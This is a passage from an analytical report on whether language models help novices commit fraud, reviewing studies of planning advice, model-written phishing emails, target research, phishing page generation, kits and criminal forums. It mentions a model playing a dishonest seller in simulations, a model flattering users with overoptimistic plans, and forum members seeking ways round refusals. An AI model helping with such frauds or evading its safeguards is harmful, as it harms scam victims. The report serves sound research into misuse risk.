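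*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though the true figure could plausibly lie between 2.6 and 6.9. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of their tools. The multiple probably doesn't carry over to fraud, because the biology tasks had previously required trained practitioners, whereas a simple scam needs little specialised knowledge. But the experiment does show that novices with a search engine can't always find and apply what is on the web.

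The closest comparison involving human participants comes from computer hacking. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run a trial with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found mostly statistically insignificant differences in whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

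Novices gained most on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but didn't help them equally at every later step. Planning advice may similarly lead more people to begin a fraud without making them much better at finishing it. Safeguards also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that group needed three or more further attempts.

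Mishra and Varshney's experiment did concern fraud, but its mock phishing task says more about technical setup than about choosing or organising a fraud.

### Newer models

Mai and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and RAND's work on hacking shows how quickly such results can go out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after the trial, the researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program in which a model carries out computer tasks itself. It solved every exercise in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had completed, for less than 20 US dollars in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking.

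Fraud is harder to hand over in this way. A program trying to break into a computer can detect at once whether an attempt has worked and try again, but nobody knows whether a plan for a scam is any good until real people respond to it. Still, the low scores from 2025 are weak evidence about what current models can do, especially at levels five and six of actionability, which require a model to build tools that carry out tasks.

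Safety tests of newer models mostly measure whether they refuse. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how often Claude Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help when asked for it in a single message. The model did so 94.67% of the time without the instructions that the company adds on its consumer website, and 99.53% of the time with them. In June, Anthropic had reported 96.65% without the instructions and 99.20% with them for Claude Sonnet 5. A beginner who cannot program is likely to use the website, where the instructions apply.

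These percentages cover plainly harmful requests on 16 subjects, from illegal drugs to violent extremism, so they do not isolate fraud. In longer conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found that the newer model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to requests with a legitimate-sounding purpose, a weakness Mai and colleagues had found in the older models. A model that reliably refuses some kinds of request may not refuse others. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a successor to the least helpful model in the Institute's study, played the dishonest seller in all 120 of Squire's simulated conversations.

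None of these later tests repeats the comparison with a web search, so nobody has measured how much models' advice on planning fraud has improved since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists planning and reasoning, combined with web search, as one of three capabilities that could help criminals. In the 2026 study, the only model with built-in search scored slightly lower than the version without it, perhaps because the search version had additional safeguards. The Institute plans to test AI agents and models that produce images, sound and video, which the study left out.

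### Was knowledge ever scarce?

Much of what a fraudster needs to know is public. Banks and police forces describe common scams to warn people, and criminologists publish step-by-step accounts of them. Mai and colleagues built their six stages from the Fraud Act, reports of past incidents and published crime scripts. Anyone can learn in outline how a romance scam works in an afternoon without a language model. Squire argues that labour holds fraudsters back, while Florêncio and Herley argue that bank accounts do. If either is right, a better outline will not produce many more frauds.

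Public accounts are less useful to someone who wants to commit the crime. They are written for victims and investigators, so they explain how to recognise a fraud and leave out how an offender deals with an ordinary setback. They also describe typical cases, so a beginner has to work out what applies to him. A model can answer questions about his own circumstances in an order that suits him, which is the difference between levels two and four on the information scale. Offenders have usually got that kind of help from each other, in person or on forums. A model that reaches level four, as 7.5% of the answers did, could partly replace a mentor for a beginner with no contacts.

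How much planning advice helps depends on the fraud. Daniel already knows what people expect when they book a cottage, so he would gain little from a general plan. CEO impersonation requires some knowledge of how companies approve payments, which a warehouse worker may not have. Planning advice should help more there, and the models in the study provided information more readily about that fraud than about the other two.

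A beginner also has to recognise bad advice. Specialists tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, on biological research. Anthropic found that it tended to accept the user's framing of a problem, produced overoptimistic plans, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, and missed how errors build up over a project with many steps. The specialists knew enough to object. Nobody has tested whether a model has the same faults when it plans a fraud, but if it does, a beginner would find them hard to notice. Daniel could receive a clear, well-organised plan that has the deposit paid into his own bank account, and he might not see the problem until the family complained.

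## Writing messages, inventing identities and choosing targets

Once Daniel has a plan, he has to write to strangers under an invented identity. Before language models, this stage required fluent writing, an invented person whose details stayed consistent across messages and, in some frauds, research on the targets. Some beginners could already do this. Daniel writes English well enough to describe a cottage, he can use real listings as examples, and he doesn't have to research anyone, because families looking for a holiday will come to him. A model might save him an evening's work. But if he wants to offer the cottage to families in Germany and speaks no German, he can't write the listing himself or judge whether a translation sounds natural.

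There is good evidence that language models make scam messages easier to produce. Whether those messages are more persuasive depends on what they are compared with. None of the main experiments followed anyone as far as a payment, so they don't show whether more victims lose money.

### Second languages and invented people

Long before ChatGPT, beginners could use free online translation to write in a foreign language. A language model can also rewrite a stiff translation as a friendly letter from a retired couple, and then answer the reply.

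Three former forced labourers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters, in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), that they had routinely used ChatGPT for translation, role-play and believable answers to victims' questions. The compound workers in Gressel and colleagues' interviews used models in much the same way. A lone beginner has the same problem with language but lacks the syndicate that supported these workers, so their accounts are better evidence about translation than about the rest of a fraud.

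Someone who uses a model to write in a language they don't know can't check the text themselves. According to Security Today's *Scam Sites at Scale* (2024), the security company Netcraft found that fraudsters had missed a model's mistakes on sites in languages they didn't speak. On many sites, the text warned visitors about the fraud that the site was carrying out.

Securelist's *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers* describes similar leftovers on imitation cryptocurrency sites. Some pages included a model's refusal to write the article the scammer had requested, or its apology for an answer that was too short. One included a notice that the model's information ended in September 2021. The scammers produced these pages automatically and in bulk, so probably nobody read them before they went online. The pages show that some scammers use models carelessly, but not how many, because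 scammers who delete such text leave no such trace.

Inventing a person is easier than translating, and most beginners could already do it, at least crudely. A model makes the work faster and adds detail, and it can produce a ready-to-use dating profile, as one did for Mai and colleagues. A false identity also has to suit the recipient's surroundings, and the model may have no information about them. In a 2025 survey, an American worker who judged model-written emails called one greeting "way too white collar for the people I am interacting with". Keeping an identity consistent over weeks of conversation is part of the victim-handling stage.

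Other kinds of model produce synthetic photographs, voices and video. Such media may add little to a simple listing, because Daniel can copy photographs of a real cottage.

### How much scam email models write

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, on the first large-scale measurement of model-written text in unsolicited and malicious emails. The study, presented at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, covers emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers trained software to recognise model-written text and assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could then estimate how often the software mislabelled human writing by counting the older emails it marked as model-written.

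*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) reports that models were writing 51% of spam by April 2025. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior person in an organisation to transfer money. Model-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent than other emails. Some were reworded versions of a single message, perhaps to test which wording worked best. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails and had not changed their strategies.

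This is strong evidence that models have made scam text easier to produce, because bulk senders would probably not have adopted them otherwise. It is weaker evidence that models help beginners. The software can detect text written by a model, but it does not show how experienced the sender is, and anyone sending spam in bulk already has mailing lists and a way to deliver it. Spam also includes a lot of advertising that is unwanted but not fraudulent. Barracuda suggests that models help attackers whose native language differs from their targets'. This fits the data, because most recipients lived in countries where English is widely spoken. But the study did not identify the senders, so it could not check what languages they spoke.

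*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues), a review of 56 studies of model-written phishing, cites a later industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. "Signs of AI use" could cover much more than a model writing the message, so the figure does not show that the share has risen from 51%.

### Stock messages and experts

Researchers test whether model-written messages are more persuasive by sending people harmless phishing emails and counting how many click on the link. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), by the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and colleagues, was one of the first such studies and had 112 participants. Between 19% and 28% clicked on generic phishing emails, 30% to 44% on emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% on emails written using an expert method for making them credible and relevant.

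Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that a newer model had caught up with human experts at spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. They divided 101 students and other people connected with universities into four groups. Ordinary spam, altered until email programs stopped blocking it, fooled 12% of the first group. An email by human experts fooled 54% of the second, and emails that a model researched and wrote without help fooled 54% of the third. When a person could correct the model's work, the emails fooled 56% of the fourth.

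With only about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so the model could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. The model also had an advantage, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group while the model tailored one to each person. It was operated by researchers rather than a beginner, and they spent about 260 hours building the system around it and wrote instructions more than 2,000 characters long.

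Experts did much better than models in a larger test. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university during its phishing-awareness training. Emails that models had tailored to the recipient got clicks from 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a general email by a model and 4.1% for a template from earlier training. A senior researcher who knew phishing well wrote to 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each, and 24.2% of them clicked. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. On the same basis it would be 10.4%.)

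Czybik and colleagues conclude that having a model tailor emails almost triples the click rate. Part of that difference may come from who received which email, because the tailored emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the general ones went to people without any. The researchers also sent general emails to 600 people who did have information online, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup and the email. Tailoring still helped, but perhaps less than the researchers concluded.

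The test on older people had no comparison group, so it does not show that a model's emails work better than anybody else's. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) describe how they and Reuters journalists sent model-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, though in a group this small the true rate could plausibly lie between about 6% and 18%. Each volunteer received up to three emails, so only 12 of the 268 emails, or 4.5%, succeeded. By comparison, 5.8% of emails succeeded in simulated attacks that clients of the security company Proofpoint ran on their own employees in 2024, according to Carrier Management. But office workers and retired people may behave differently, and the volunteers may have been more careful because they knew they were in a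 study of emails.

This test comes closest to showing what a non-specialist can do. The reporters used ordinary chatbots to write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, five of which got clicks. A beginner could do the same, but might choose worse emails without a phishing expert as a partner, which the reporters had.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, compared model-written emails with one another. In a survey that ended in May 2025, 180 American workers judged emails with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. The share of responses in which a worker chose to open the link rose from 31.9% when the email named only the workplace to 43.0% when it also mentioned a colleague and a shared project. The participants knew the emails were simulated, and no link worked, so these figures describe stated intentions and are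 not comparable with click rates.

| People tested | Model-written emails | Stock message | Expert's emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 participants | 30–44% | 19–28% | 69–79% |
| 101 students and others at universities | 54% (tailored) | 12% | 54% |
| 7,741 university employees | 10.0% (tailored), 3.7% (general) | 4.1% | 24.2% |
| 108 older volunteers | 11% (at least one click) | Not tested | Not tested |
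| 180 American workers (intentions only) | 31.9–43.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these experiments had a group of beginners writing their own messages, so none measured how much a model helps a beginner. The nearest substitute for such a group is the stock message, which a beginner can copy. The German study suggests that, compared with a stock message, a model adds nothing if it writes one general email for everybody but a good deal if it tailors each email. Copying also has drawbacks that click rates don't measure. Email programs blocked Heiding and colleagues' spam until the researchers changed it, partly because people had already reported its text or links. A beginner writing in a foreign language could copy a stock message but could not safely adapt it. A model may help such a beginner a lot, but these studies did not test that.

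The rates may also understate what current models can do. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a private computer. In a brief trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than those models did. The survey of American workers used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### Researching and choosing targets

Before language models, fraudsters had to choose between sending everybody the same message and spending time on a message for one person. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) describes mass messages as cheap and ineffective, and personal ones as expensive and effective. Most of the work in a personal message is research. Working by hand on four people, Heiding and colleagues took about 23 minutes to gather information on each person and 10 minutes to write the email, while their automated system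 did both for around four cents.

The system found accurate and useful information on 88% of participants, found little on 8%, and described the wrong person in 4% of cases. Its search was easier because participants had already stated their university and field. Czybik and colleagues started with only email addresses, found public information for 52% of a university's employees, and wrote tailored emails for less than three cents each.

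More information did not make the emails more effective. About 12% of people with small or moderate amounts of information online clicked on the tailored emails, but people with the most information were significantly less likely to click. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and stray from the details that would have made the message personal. People with long public profiles may also be more cautious. The expert reached 24.2% with the same kind of public information, so deciding what to use was a large part of the skill.

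Mistakes can make tailoring backfire. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, a third of the comments about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant who did not write lesson plans received an email about them. The participants had supplied the facts about their jobs, so a fraudster relying on web searches would probably make more mistakes. Almost all the comments about how the message was sent were also negative, because people expected some requests to come by phone or workplace chat.

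*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a user study of emails that a model wrote from public social media data. Participants rated these emails as more realistic than real phishing emails (4.17 versus 3.77 on average). Among the 35 model-written emails, the more personal ones tended to seem less suspicious, with a correlation of −0.49. The study measured opinions rather than clicks and used old scams for comparison, but its results fit the pattern in the click rates.

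Easier research helps a beginner only in frauds that depend on it, such as CEO impersonation, where the fraudster has to know who works for whom. Daniel's cottage fraud doesn't require any. A beginner without programming skill would also find it hard to build a system like the researchers', although he could ask a chatbot to look up one person at a time.

### From a click to a payment

Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve people who clicked as "compromised", but nobody loses money just by clicking. The victim still has to trust the page and enter details or send a payment, and the payment has to go through. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, had earlier given his credit card details to a real scammer who said he owed a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the charge.

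Heiding and colleagues included these later steps in their estimate of what phishing earns. In simplified form:

takings per email = P(click) × P(payment after a click) × size of payment

The estimate of what a scam email earns multiplies three numbers: the click rate, the share of people who click and then lose money, and the amount each victim loses. The click rate comes from the experiment, and the loss of 136 dollars per victim comes from industry estimates. No credible estimate was found for the share who lose money after clicking, so the calculation uses conversion rates from legitimate marketing, where 2.35% is typical. With a click rate of 54%, a tailored email earns 0.54 × 0.0235 × 136 dollars, or about 1.73 dollars, compared with 38 cents for the stock message at 12%. But marketing conversion rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries, so the tailored email could earn anything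 from 44 cents to 5.80 dollars.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who clicks is equally likely to pay. If a tailored email mainly attracts cautious people who stop at the next page, clicks could more than quadruple while payments hardly rise.

The available statistics don't show how much language models have added to fraud losses. Chen and colleagues cite more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. That is tiny next to the nearly $4.9 billion that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen quote. But the first figure is probably a severe undercount, because victims rarely know whether a model wrote the message.

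Chen and colleagues also cite an industry report that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues' experiment with 101 volunteers found the same two figures. If the report's figures come from that experiment, results from volunteers are being presented as a description of real crime.

### Whether bad writing was useful

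A fraudster may not want better writing. Cormac Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that an implausible letter can work in the scammer's favour. Sending an advance-fee letter costs almost nothing, but each reply takes work, and most people who reply will never pay. A ridiculous story puts off sceptics before they take up the scammer's time, and the few people who still answer are the most likely to pay.

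Suppose, with invented figures, that each victim who pays sends 1,000 dollars.

| | Plausible letter | Implausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| Victims who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Takings | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $20 | −$10,000 | $7,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs 2 cents | $9,980 | $7,999 |

At 20 dollars a conversation, the plausible letter loses a lot of money even though it finds more victims. At two cents, roughly the cost in Squire's simulations, it earns more, because the scammer can afford to talk to people who will never pay. In this example, the plausible letter is the better choice when a conversation costs less than about 2.11 dollars. Cheap conversations therefore reduce the need to screen people out, provided a model can handle them without much supervision.

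Daniel could end up worse off if a model writes him a more attractive listing but he still answers every inquiry himself after work. He may spend his few free hours on careful families who want to see the cottage before paying.

The spread of model-written spam suggests that many senders see no advantage in bad grammar, since they are removing it. Herley's argument could still be right, because it concerns the story more than the spelling. A model can write an absurd story in perfect English, and Barracuda found that senders were changing their language more than their tactics. The argument never applied to phishing for passwords on a fake page, where the fraudster doesn't have to talk to the people who click.

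## Building sites and technical setup

A fraudster with a fake login page doesn't have to talk to victims, but somebody has to build the page, put it online and keep it there. Daniel can advertise his cottage with an ordinary account on a rental site and no code, while a fraudster who wants bank passwords needs a page that looks like the bank's and stores what people type.

The two main studies of beginners at this stage seem to contradict each other. An experiment with students found that AI tools made an enormous difference, but a study of criminal forums found that they made very little difference.

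### An experiment with thirty students

Mishra and Varshney recruited 30 first-year undergraduates who had no experience of phishing or web programming and were not studying computer science or electrical engineering. After a short introduction to phishing, each student had to write a phishing email and build a matching web page with username and password fields. Fifteen students, chosen at random, could use anything on the internet, including tutorials and public code repositories, except AI tools. The other fifteen could use only AI tools such as ChatGPT. All the students worked in a laboratory over five days, fitting the tasks around their classes, while the principal investigator watched and timed them.

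| | Internet only | AI tools only |
|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 3 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Average working time | 7 hours | 3 hours |

The students' success rate was 80 percentage points higher with AI than with web search. Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be as low as about 50 points, but chance alone would produce such a lopsided split only about once in 100,000 experiments. All the students had recently passed a competitive entrance exam, so they were probably quicker learners than most beginners, yet 12 of the 15 without AI failed.

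Mishra and Varshney also report that the AI group completed 5.0 tasks an hour and the internet group 0.43, a ratio of 11.6. They reached these rates by dividing the completions of a whole group by the hours of one average member:

15 ÷ 3 = 5.0  and  3 ÷ 7 = 0.43

No student finished five tasks in an hour. Fifteen people working three hours each put in 45 hours, and fifteen people working seven hours each put in 105, so the correct rates are:

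15 ÷ 45 = 0.33  and  3 ÷ 105 = 0.03

Because the groups were the same size, the mistake makes both rates fifteen times too high and doesn't change the ratio between them. The AI group put in three hours of work for each completed email and page, and the internet group put in 35.

The experiment covered only part of a real phishing attack because, for ethical reasons, nobody sent an email or put a page online. The results also combine two stages of fraud, content and technical setup, because a student had to produce both the email and the page. Most undergraduates can write a plausible email, so the 12 who failed probably had trouble with the page, but Mishra and Varshney do not report the two tasks separately. They call the finished work functional but do not describe testing whether each page stored what a visitor typed.

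The experiment also had no group with a ready-made kit. Students in the internet group could search public code, which includes free page templates, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone looked for one. If they looked and failed, kits are harder for a beginner to find or use than experienced criminals might suppose. If they thought they had to write the page themselves, the experiment overstates how much a model helps someone willing to copy one.

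Mishra and Varshney's survey of 90 other novices is much weaker evidence. They asked them to imagine launching a phishing attack with different kinds of help and to rate their confidence out of ten. The average was 2.5 with no help, 4.5 with printed books, 6.5 with the internet and 8.5 with AI tools. The paper's headline increase of 240% compares AI with no help, whereas the increase over the internet is 31%. Nobody attempted an attack, and each step adds exactly two points, as might happen if people simply ranked the four options from worst to best. The survey is therefore better evidence of the reputation of AI tools than of skill, although confidence may matter if it persuades more people to try.

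### What forum members said

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect among people already interested in cybercrime. They selected 97,895 forum threads from an archive of more than 100 million posts. The threads all mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher went through more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

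Beginners in these threads mostly asked for things, such as free access to a chatbot, a cheap premium account or a way round a refusal. The success stories came largely from people who could already program, and many were about their day jobs or hobbies. One member had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT produced one that worked first time. When another member posted a method for disguising malicious code with a model's help, a more experienced one joked that a security analyst facing such opponents would need to work only an hour a day.

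For tasks specific to crime, members still preferred scripts that somebody else had written. These scripts have usually worked for other people, and the seller or other users can explain how to run them. A model generates new code each time, so the user has to test it. Existing scripts are less useful to beginners without money, however, because sellers charge for them while they are effective and tend to give them away only after they have stopped working well.

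Chatbots sold for crime attracted many requests for free access and excited posts about their answers on illegal subjects, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn a skill or build a working tool. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that customers could get the same results elsewhere. Forum interest in such products declined from early 2024. The security company Rapid7 found a similar market in 2026, in which most services repackaged commercial or openly downloadable models and sold them by subscription, often with private customer support. The packaging may help a beginner who cannot install a model, but it does not make the model better at building a site.

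Forum members seem to have enjoyed trying out these chatbots and talking about them together, as they do with other hacking tools. They were less pleased when others used chatbots to write forum posts, because they had come to talk to people. Newcomers who learn from other members want that company too, but Daniel may not miss it because he only wants a deposit for a cottage.

In 2026, coding with AI became normal on the forums. From January, members took up Anthropic's Claude in large numbers, as programmers elsewhere were doing, and used it overwhelmingly for general software. Newcomers complained that they could not get anything useful out of it without expertise, and other members had ended up with programs they could not maintain. People often announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Hughes and colleagues treat this as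 a sign of a crowded market. It also shows that people were finishing projects, though it is unclear how many of them could not program before.

### Who is missing from the forums

The evidence from 2026 is weaker than the earlier evidence. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads, and Hughes and colleagues had already found that this method favours long discussions of AI coding over more typical posts. In the earlier collection, the model labelled 106 threads as showing someone overcoming a barrier with AI. When the researchers read the threads, they found its detailed labels were almost always wrong, so the study provides no count of beginners who succeeded.

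The forums may not include beginners like Daniel, groups that talk in private, or people who keep quiet about a profitable method. Hughes and colleagues also say their data offers little direct insight into fraud against companies, which more professional operations seem to carry out.

The lack of new guides and tools for sale is good evidence about products that criminals can sell to each other, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that anyone can use directly. In Hughes and colleagues' own material, for example, some forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, but no market for such bots developed because other members told them to use ordinary commercial products. Similarly, if a chatbot can build a beginner's page in an afternoon, he may not need to buy anything from a forum member.

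### Generated pages compared with real kits

A later study, *PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used 14 models to produce 28,121 pages imitating four well-known companies. Unlike the students' experiment, it compared the generated pages with 64 kits that real attackers had used to imitate the same companies. The researchers had software type invented details into each generated page, then checked whether the page had stored them. They did not repair any code by hand, because they wanted to represent an attacker with little programming knowledge.

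| | Pages made by models | Real kits |
|---|---|---|
| Worked from start to finish | 38.7% | 57.8% |
| Showed the company's name | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Showed a recognisable logo | 18.2% | 42.2% |

Kits were better on average, but results varied widely between models. Three mainstream models did better than the kits, producing working pages 70.9%, 79.1% and 89.7% of the time. Uncensored models rarely exceeded 45%, so their willingness to answer did not make up for their weaker programming.

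The figure for kits may be too low. The researchers could not verify 13 of the 64 because the user still had to fill in the address that would receive the stolen data. Of the other 51, 37 (73%) worked, a slightly higher rate than for one of the three strong models. With so few kits, both the original figure and this one could be off by about 12 points. Even if a kit works in a laboratory, a beginner may not know how to install it.

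The figures for models may overstate what a beginner could achieve. Before testing the pages, Ji and colleagues found 9,383 flawed ones and regenerated them, using better instructions where necessary. A beginner might not have noticed the flaws. The most common one was particularly hard to spot because the page appeared to accept a visitor's details but did not save them.

A beginner can try again, of course. If each attempt had an independent 38.7% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in five would be:

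1 − 0.613⁵ ≈ 0.91

The commercial models cost between a fifth of a cent and 71 cents a page, so five attempts would be cheap. But a weak model is likely to repeat its mistakes, so the attempts are not really independent. The beginner also has to recognise which of the five pages works. Forum members described the same difficulty when they said people who could not program did not know which part of their code had broken.

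The pages were not very convincing. Sixty-one people recruited online compared a sample of them with the real sites and rated their similarity at an average of 2.02 out of 5. This is a harsher test than a victim would apply, since a victim sees only the fake. The raters did not score the kits, so the results don't show whether the pages or the kits would fool more visitors. The scores also matter less for a fraud like Daniel's, because a page for an invented cottage doesn't have to resemble any particular site.

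Kits are widely copied and reused. Ji and colleagues cite one study in which 90% of kits shared at least 90% of their code with another kit, and a second in which the same landing page script appeared on an average of 47 web domains. But kits cover only the companies their developers chose, usually popular ones. Somebody who wants to imitate a small regional firm may not find a kit, and a language model's help should then be compared with building the page by hand.

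### How both results can be true

The students and the forum members were mostly attempting different kinds of work. A login page is relatively simple to program, but forum discussions also cover malware, hiding code from security programs and managing hijacked computers, where a novice's ignorance causes more trouble. One forum member advised against using AI for programming because it quickly eroded a person's skills, but thought it seemed viable for phishing. This is only one person's opinion, though it carries more weight coming from someone sceptical of AI.

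The baselines also differed, since the students had the web and the forum members had ready-made scripts. Twenty per cent of students finished with the internet alone, between 58% and 73% of the kits worked, and the three strongest models produced working pages between 71% and 90% of the time. The strong models are thus 51 to 70 percentage points ahead of a web search, but somewhere between 2 points behind a kit and 32 points ahead of it. These numbers come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that a model could greatly improve the chances of a beginner who has no kit and make little difference to one who has.

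Finally, the studies measured success at different points. Mishra and Varshney stopped measuring once a student had an email and a page. Forum members cared about income, and by 2026 some were finishing software that earned them nothing. A beginner can therefore make progress at technical setup without changing the amount of fraud a forum study would detect.

The evidence supports the conclusion that language models make building a simple web page much easier for beginners who haven't learned how, but not that they help similarly with malicious software or other complex tools.

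Safeguards may work well for some parts of technical setup but badly for building login pages. On the forums, methods of getting round safeguards became increasingly elaborate in 2026, which suggests that the simpler ones had stopped working. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking what people charge for forbidden output, since a rising price would mean that it had become harder to get. But all 15 students with AI tools finished their tasks, and Ji and colleagues got an answer to 96.8% of their requests. Honest programmers ask for login pages every day, so there is less reason for a model to refuse them than to refuse malicious code.

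### Getting a page online

Neither the students nor Ji and colleagues had to put a page on the internet. Scammers could do this cheaply before language models existed. Securelist notes that they could already automate the registration of web addresses and use free hosting, and that models let them fill the pages with large amounts of varied, fairly good text. Producing such text had previously required costly manual work.

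AI website builders, which create a site from a typed description and host it, may be the more important development for a beginner. Proofpoint reported in August 2025 that criminals were increasingly using one of them for phishing and other fraud. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Proofpoint's researchers used the builder to make imitations of well-known business software that could steal passwords, and met no technical barriers or safeguards. TechRadar reported that Proofpoint had seen tens of thousands of the builder's web addresses in malicious campaigns since February 2025, and that the company behind the builder was introducing protections.

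Proofpoint singled out AI website builders as tools that were lowering the barrier to cybercrime, but said that emails and scripts written by language models had had little impact. Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing* reproduces part of its report.

In the cases researchers have described, however, many of the users do not look like beginners. Proofpoint found that the builder's pages led victims to established phishing kits. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two phishing pages in May 2025 that attackers had made with an AI builder. Both pages only linked to the attackers' own separate sites, which stole the passwords. Somebody who already has a kit or a password-stealing site can use a builder to quickly make a new page that leads victims to it. Daniel has neither, but he would need only a site with pictures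 of a cottage and a contact address.

Companies that run website builders can also intervene by removing sites they host and closing the accounts, but this may just send criminals elsewhere. Davison (2026), in *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform*, reports that the security company Kaspersky, which had already described similar attacks through other legitimate services, found attackers misusing another service for creating and hosting web applications.

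### Kits with models built in

Comparing a model with a kit is becoming harder because sellers have started to put models into their kits. In April 2025, Netcraft described a phishing service that had added AI features for building and translating pages without programming knowledge. The seller told customers that the update would make it easier to get started. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, October 2026) described a rented service with its own AI studio, and *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (Malwarebytes, 2026) described another such kit.

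The ready-made templates in such a kit may be more useful than its AI. According to a summary on daily.dev, the security company Varonis examined the kit that Malwarebytes later described and found that its AI assistant was at an early stage, producing campaign outlines that the user still had to complete. The kit also came with more than 40 templates, which probably saved a buyer more work than the assistant did. The kit was still under development, so the assistant may have improved since.

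Prices vary widely:

- Markovic (2026), in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*, describes more than 100 fake subscription sites that charged up to 2,000 dollars a year, and whose operators used a toolkit costing 249 dollars.
- SC Media reported in June 2026 that subscriptions to one phishing service with AI features cost from 600 to 1,500 dollars.
- Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, gives a price of 6,000 dollars for a kit with built-in models.

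An established group can spread such a cost over many victims, but a beginner has to pay before he knows whether his first fraud will work. If Daniel asked each family for a 300-dollar deposit (an invented figure), he would have to deceive 20 families to pay for the most expensive kit. A chatbot costs him little or nothing, and this saving is a form of uplift that a comparison of working pages does not measure.

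Renting a phishing service is increasingly easy for those who can pay. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) examined a dozen Chinese-language phishing services, described them all as mature, and concluded that they lower the barrier to entry. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reported that the security company Huntress saw one type of phishing that gets past identity checks increase by 1,380% from the second half of 2025 to the first four months of 2026. Huntress linked much of the activity to subscription services that combine kits with AI. Since customers get both together, the increase does not show how much the AI contributed.

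Customers who depend on a phishing service can all lose their tools at once. Fadilpašić (2026), in *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*, reports that the authorities seized the servers and money of one such operation. A beginner who had made his own page would not have lost it in that seizure.

As these services improve, the baseline for measuring uplift rises. Fraud could become much easier for a beginner with money even as an ordinary chatbot provides less uplift, because the best alternative to the chatbot would be a kit with a built-in language model.

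### An automated production line

Reyes and colleagues made their promotional video from a product photograph by connecting commercial AI services with an automation program that doesn't require advanced programming. One model turned the real product into an invented luxury version, and another wrote a sales pitch. Other services then placed the product in the hands of a synthetic presenter and made a video of the presenter delivering the pitch. The program started each job when the previous one finished, so the process needed very little human input.

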